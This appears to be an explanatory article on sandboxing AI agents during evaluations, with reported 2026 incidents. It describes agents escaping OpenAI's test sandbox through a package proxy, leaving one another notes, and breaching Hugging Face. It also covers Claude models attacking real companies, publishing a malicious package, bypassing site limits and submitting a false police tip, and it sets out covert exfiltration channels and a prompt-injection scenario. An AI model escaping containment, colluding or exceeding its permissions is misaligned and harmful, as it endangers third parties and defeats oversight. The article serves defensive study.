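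In a test environment, researchers let a model attempt dangerous tasks, often with its safety filters off. AISI publishes Inspect, a framework for such tests. AISI reports in *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* that it has helped the US Centre for AI Standards and Innovation and two testing organisations, METR and Apollo Research, adopt its sandboxes. Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends in the commands the model requests. AISI's developer documentation, *Sandboxing*, describes containers as the typical choice. The toolkit also supports virtual machines for high-risk tests and Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines.

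AISI's guidance classifies isolation along three axes. Tooling covers which tools the model may use and whether it can run code. Host isolation keeps the model from escaping to the host computer or damaging it, and network isolation controls its contact with other systems. Each team chooses a level on every axis to suit the risks of its test. Separating the axes is useful because strength on one does not make up for weakness on another. For example, a model in a virtual machine with full internet access has no network isolation, even if its host isolation is excellent.

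Inspect has to read the sandbox's output, so a confined agent might use that output to attack Inspect's own code. AISI acknowledges this risk and is considering defences.

### Installing a package and running the tests

Suppose the shop asks a coding agent to fix a bug in its order-processing program. The agent has to install a package for handling dates and then run the program's tests. The operator runs the agent's commands in a Firecracker microVM with a copy of the source code and some invented orders. As long as the microVM has no network connection, the trusted computing base consists mainly of the processor, the host kernel, Firecracker, and the program outside the microVM that passes commands in and reads the results.

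To install the package, the microVM has to connect to a registry, a service from which programmers download packages. This requires a virtual network device and a firewall on the host that allows only this connection. Both become part of the trusted computing base, and both handle data that the confined code has chosen. Installation also brings in more untrusted code, because a package may require others by different authors, and many packages can run a set-up program during installation. A single command can therefore run code from dozens of authors inside the microVM.

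The tests may also need a database. If the operator connects the microVM to the shop's real one, the database server and its access rules must prevent the agent from reading or deleting orders. A temporary database inside the microVM avoids this.

Finally, the agent has to deliver its fix, which often means uploading it to a code-hosting service with an access key. If the key is inside the microVM, any package there may be able to copy it. The operator can instead leave the key with an outside program, which adds it to approved requests. Confined code can then use the key through that program but can't copy it for use elsewhere. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends something similar for cybersecurity tests, where the sandbox should normally connect only to the model's programming interface and the keys for that interface should stay outside the sandbox.

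The operator has three main ways to supply the date package. It can give the agent full network access, provide an allowlisted proxy that forwards requests only to addresses on a list, or use a preloaded offline image, which is a virtual disk with everything the agent should need already installed.

| Arrangement | What has to work | What hostile code could still do | Drawback for the agent's work |
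|---|---|---|---|
| Full network access | The defences of every system the agent can reach | Send out anything it can read, and attack other computers | Almost none |
| Allowlisted proxy | The firewall, the proxy and every service on the list | Misuse a permitted service, or exploit a flaw in the proxy | Work stops when a necessary address is not on the list |
| Preloaded offline image | The settings that keep the network off | Falsify the test results or hide something in the code it returns | The operator has to rebuild the image when a package is missing |

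The proxy greatly reduces the number of systems that confined code can contact, but it has to be connected to the internet itself, so an attacker who takes it over can use that connection. The proxy's list of allowed sites can also be too broad. If it includes a site where anyone can publish files, a hostile package can upload the shop's source code there without exploiting any vulnerability.

Confined code can leak information even through a connection meant only for downloads, because it chooses what to request. An invented package name of 25 letters and digits can carry 25 × log₂ 36 ≈ 129 bits, enough for a 128-bit key. Like the bill in Lampson's example, the request is a legitimate message that also carries hidden information. An attacker would still have to see the request, so the risk is lower if the operator runs the registry and keeps its records private.

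A malicious date package still runs in an offline image, but it has no network connection to report what it finds. The operator has to download the packages at some point, preferably in a separate sandbox that contains nothing secret. The NCSC recommends a similar arrangement for particularly risky work. An offline image suits the shop's tests because the operator knows in advance which packages the tests need. An agent investigating an unfamiliar problem may need packages that nobody predicted.

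### The escape from OpenAI's test environment

In July 2026, agents broke out of an environment that used the second arrangement. OpenAI was running ExploitGym to measure the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it never intended to release. It had turned off the filters that normally block hacking because they would have hidden what the models could do.

Each run had its own container with no direct internet access. OpenAI let agents install packages through Artifactory, a JFrog product that stores copies of packages and fetches new ones. OpenAI ran Artifactory on its own servers. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) called this setup a "highly isolated environment".

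On 9 July, one agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its container and tried to reach the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection. The agent then got out through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, which had internet access for downloading packages. The firewall had worked, but it could not stop an agent from misusing a service that was allowed through it.

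The agents were looking for solutions to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident. The agents inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers. They found login credentials that its users had accidentally made public, and used them together with flaws in its systems.

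According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained administrator-level access to a cluster, a group of machines that run containers together. None of this improved their scores. Many agents already had the secret text that proves success, but their recorded reasoning shows that they expected the grader to check how they had obtained it, which OpenAI's version of the grader did not do.

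Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, gives the company's account of the same events, written before it knew whose agents were responsible. The company had found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign that the intruder had altered public models or datasets. A later timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), reconstructs about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July.

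Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of an AI system that sorts security alerts. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The company instead ran a freely downloadable model on its own computers.

### Two months of warnings

OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop the agents. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and gaining internet access that its task did not allow. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network. The responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that stopping it was unnecessary.

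On 4 July, the agents' heavy use of Artifactory made it crash, and responders discovered that someone had taken over its administrator functions. They rebuilt it, blocked the route they knew about and let cybersecurity tests resume on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet again through a different flaw. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intrusion there had affected OpenAI's data. It did not link its own agents to the intrusion until 20 July, after another alert.

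The repairs failed partly because agents in different containers used the same Artifactory service, where they left one another notes about flaws, credentials and unfinished work. In Lampson's terms, the service was a storage channel between programs that OpenAI had meant to isolate. Ending a run should send an attacker back to the beginning, but these agents could continue from where others had stopped. On 19 July, agents based on yet another model used material left by earlier runs to regain administrator access.

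That day, agents also used a publicly known Linux kernel flaw to escape one of Artifactory's own containers and take control of the machine running it. gVisor and microVMs are designed to reduce this risk, which arises because containers share the host's kernel. Installing a patch would also have fixed this particular flaw.

OpenAI now requires microVMs for all workloads on the research system involved, and it has removed Artifactory from that system. It initially denied these workloads all outbound network access. High-risk code must run behind two separate sets of network controls, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster. The network changes probably matter most for preventing this kind of escape. An agent in a microVM could still have attacked Artifactory, and one agent had already taken over a virtual machine without reaching the internet directly.

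OpenAI has also extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to tests like this one. Staff who receive the most severe alerts are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI found that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from this incident, so the result is weaker evidence that the monitors would catch behaviour nobody has seen before.

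### Tests with an open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems without breaking out of their test environments. The testing company Irregular had built the environments, and a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet, although the models had been told they had no internet access.

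Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because a fictional target shared its name with a real internet domain. The model used weak passwords and unprotected services to reach a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on a public registry, and fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. One of those systems was at a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to continue the attack. The shop's agent could also have installed such a package.

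SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* describes a further case from January, again in an environment accidentally connected to the internet. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken its own target, which made the task impossible. It tried to exit eight times, but the environment gave it no way to stop, and it then attacked a stranger's machine. In a later assessment, Anthropic found that the models tended to misread evidence that they were on the real internet and showed recklessness, meaning a willingness to cause harm to complete a narrow task.

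A sandbox that passes a short trial may still fail in large-scale use. Anthropic found its first three incidents among 141,006 runs, or about one for every 47,000. If incidents occurred independently at that rate, a trial of 1,000 runs would have only about a 2% chance of revealing one, while 100,000 runs would have about an 88% chance of producing at least one. These figures are a rough illustration, because incidents cluster in faulty environments, and the attack on the company with the shared name took place over four runs.

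The rate can be far higher when a task invites attacks and the internet is available. AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. There were 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had deliberately turned on internet access. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, AISI concluded that Mythos 5 had not escaped its sandbox and found no resulting real-world harm.

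AISI contained the incident about an hour after discovering it. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the institute was building network controls to restrict when agents can use the internet, along with monitoring meant to block malicious actions as they happen.

Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks outside testers to check that the sandbox is sealed before every test. It also asks them to have the model look for ways out first, under close supervision and without internet access. Testers should also confirm that each task has a solution. Instructions should prohibit internet use rather than state that there is no internet, because a false statement gives the model reason to think that real systems are part of the exercise.

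Anthropic searched its recent internal tests and found no case in which a model had broken through its sandbox to reach forbidden outside systems. Models exploited several configuration mistakes, but none of these led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

### Harm through permitted actions

Anthropic then widened its review to tests in which models were supposed to use live websites, and published the results on 9 October. In most cases, a model worked around an obstacle instead of stopping. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Claude Mythos Preview received an error from a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in the university's server, and ran its calculations there. Mythos 5 got data that normally costs money by using access tokens that a local government's website sends to every visitor.

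Other cases required no flaw. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a form despite instructions to stop before the last step, apparently because it expected another confirmation page. In a separate test on randomly chosen web pages, the same model sent Philadelphia's police a made-up tip about an unsolved homicide. Its instructions did not forbid submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic discovered it 72 days later.

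Anthropic considers the real-world effects minimal and these cases much less serious than the earlier attacks, but it has cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards work. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* adds that new tools for blocking unsafe actions stopped all the reported cases. Anthropic already knew about those cases, so the tools' success rate on new ones may be lower.

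A microVM would not have stopped the false tip, because the model had permission to use the website and the website accepts messages from anyone. A proxy could have blocked every form submission, but an agent whose job is to fill in forms would then be useless. Letting only the right submissions through requires judging what each one means. In a test, researchers can avoid that judgement by giving the model a copy of the website, but this is safe only if the model can't reach the real one. One unreleased Anthropic model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model closed it.

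Companies can also make models less likely to attempt harmful actions. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of its public products. But if a model attacked something in 5% of runs, a hundredfold reduction would still leave about five attacks in 10,000 runs for the sandbox to contain.

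For the shop, the most important permitted action is delivering the finished code. Suppose a bug report contains hidden instructions, and the agent follows them by adding a line that sends each new order to an outside address. The tests pass because they check only whether the program handles dates correctly. The microVM has no network connection, so nothing leaks while the agent is working. Then the shop installs the new version on its own server, which holds /data/orders.csv and has full internet access. The leak begins there unless someone at the shop reads the change first and notices the extra line.
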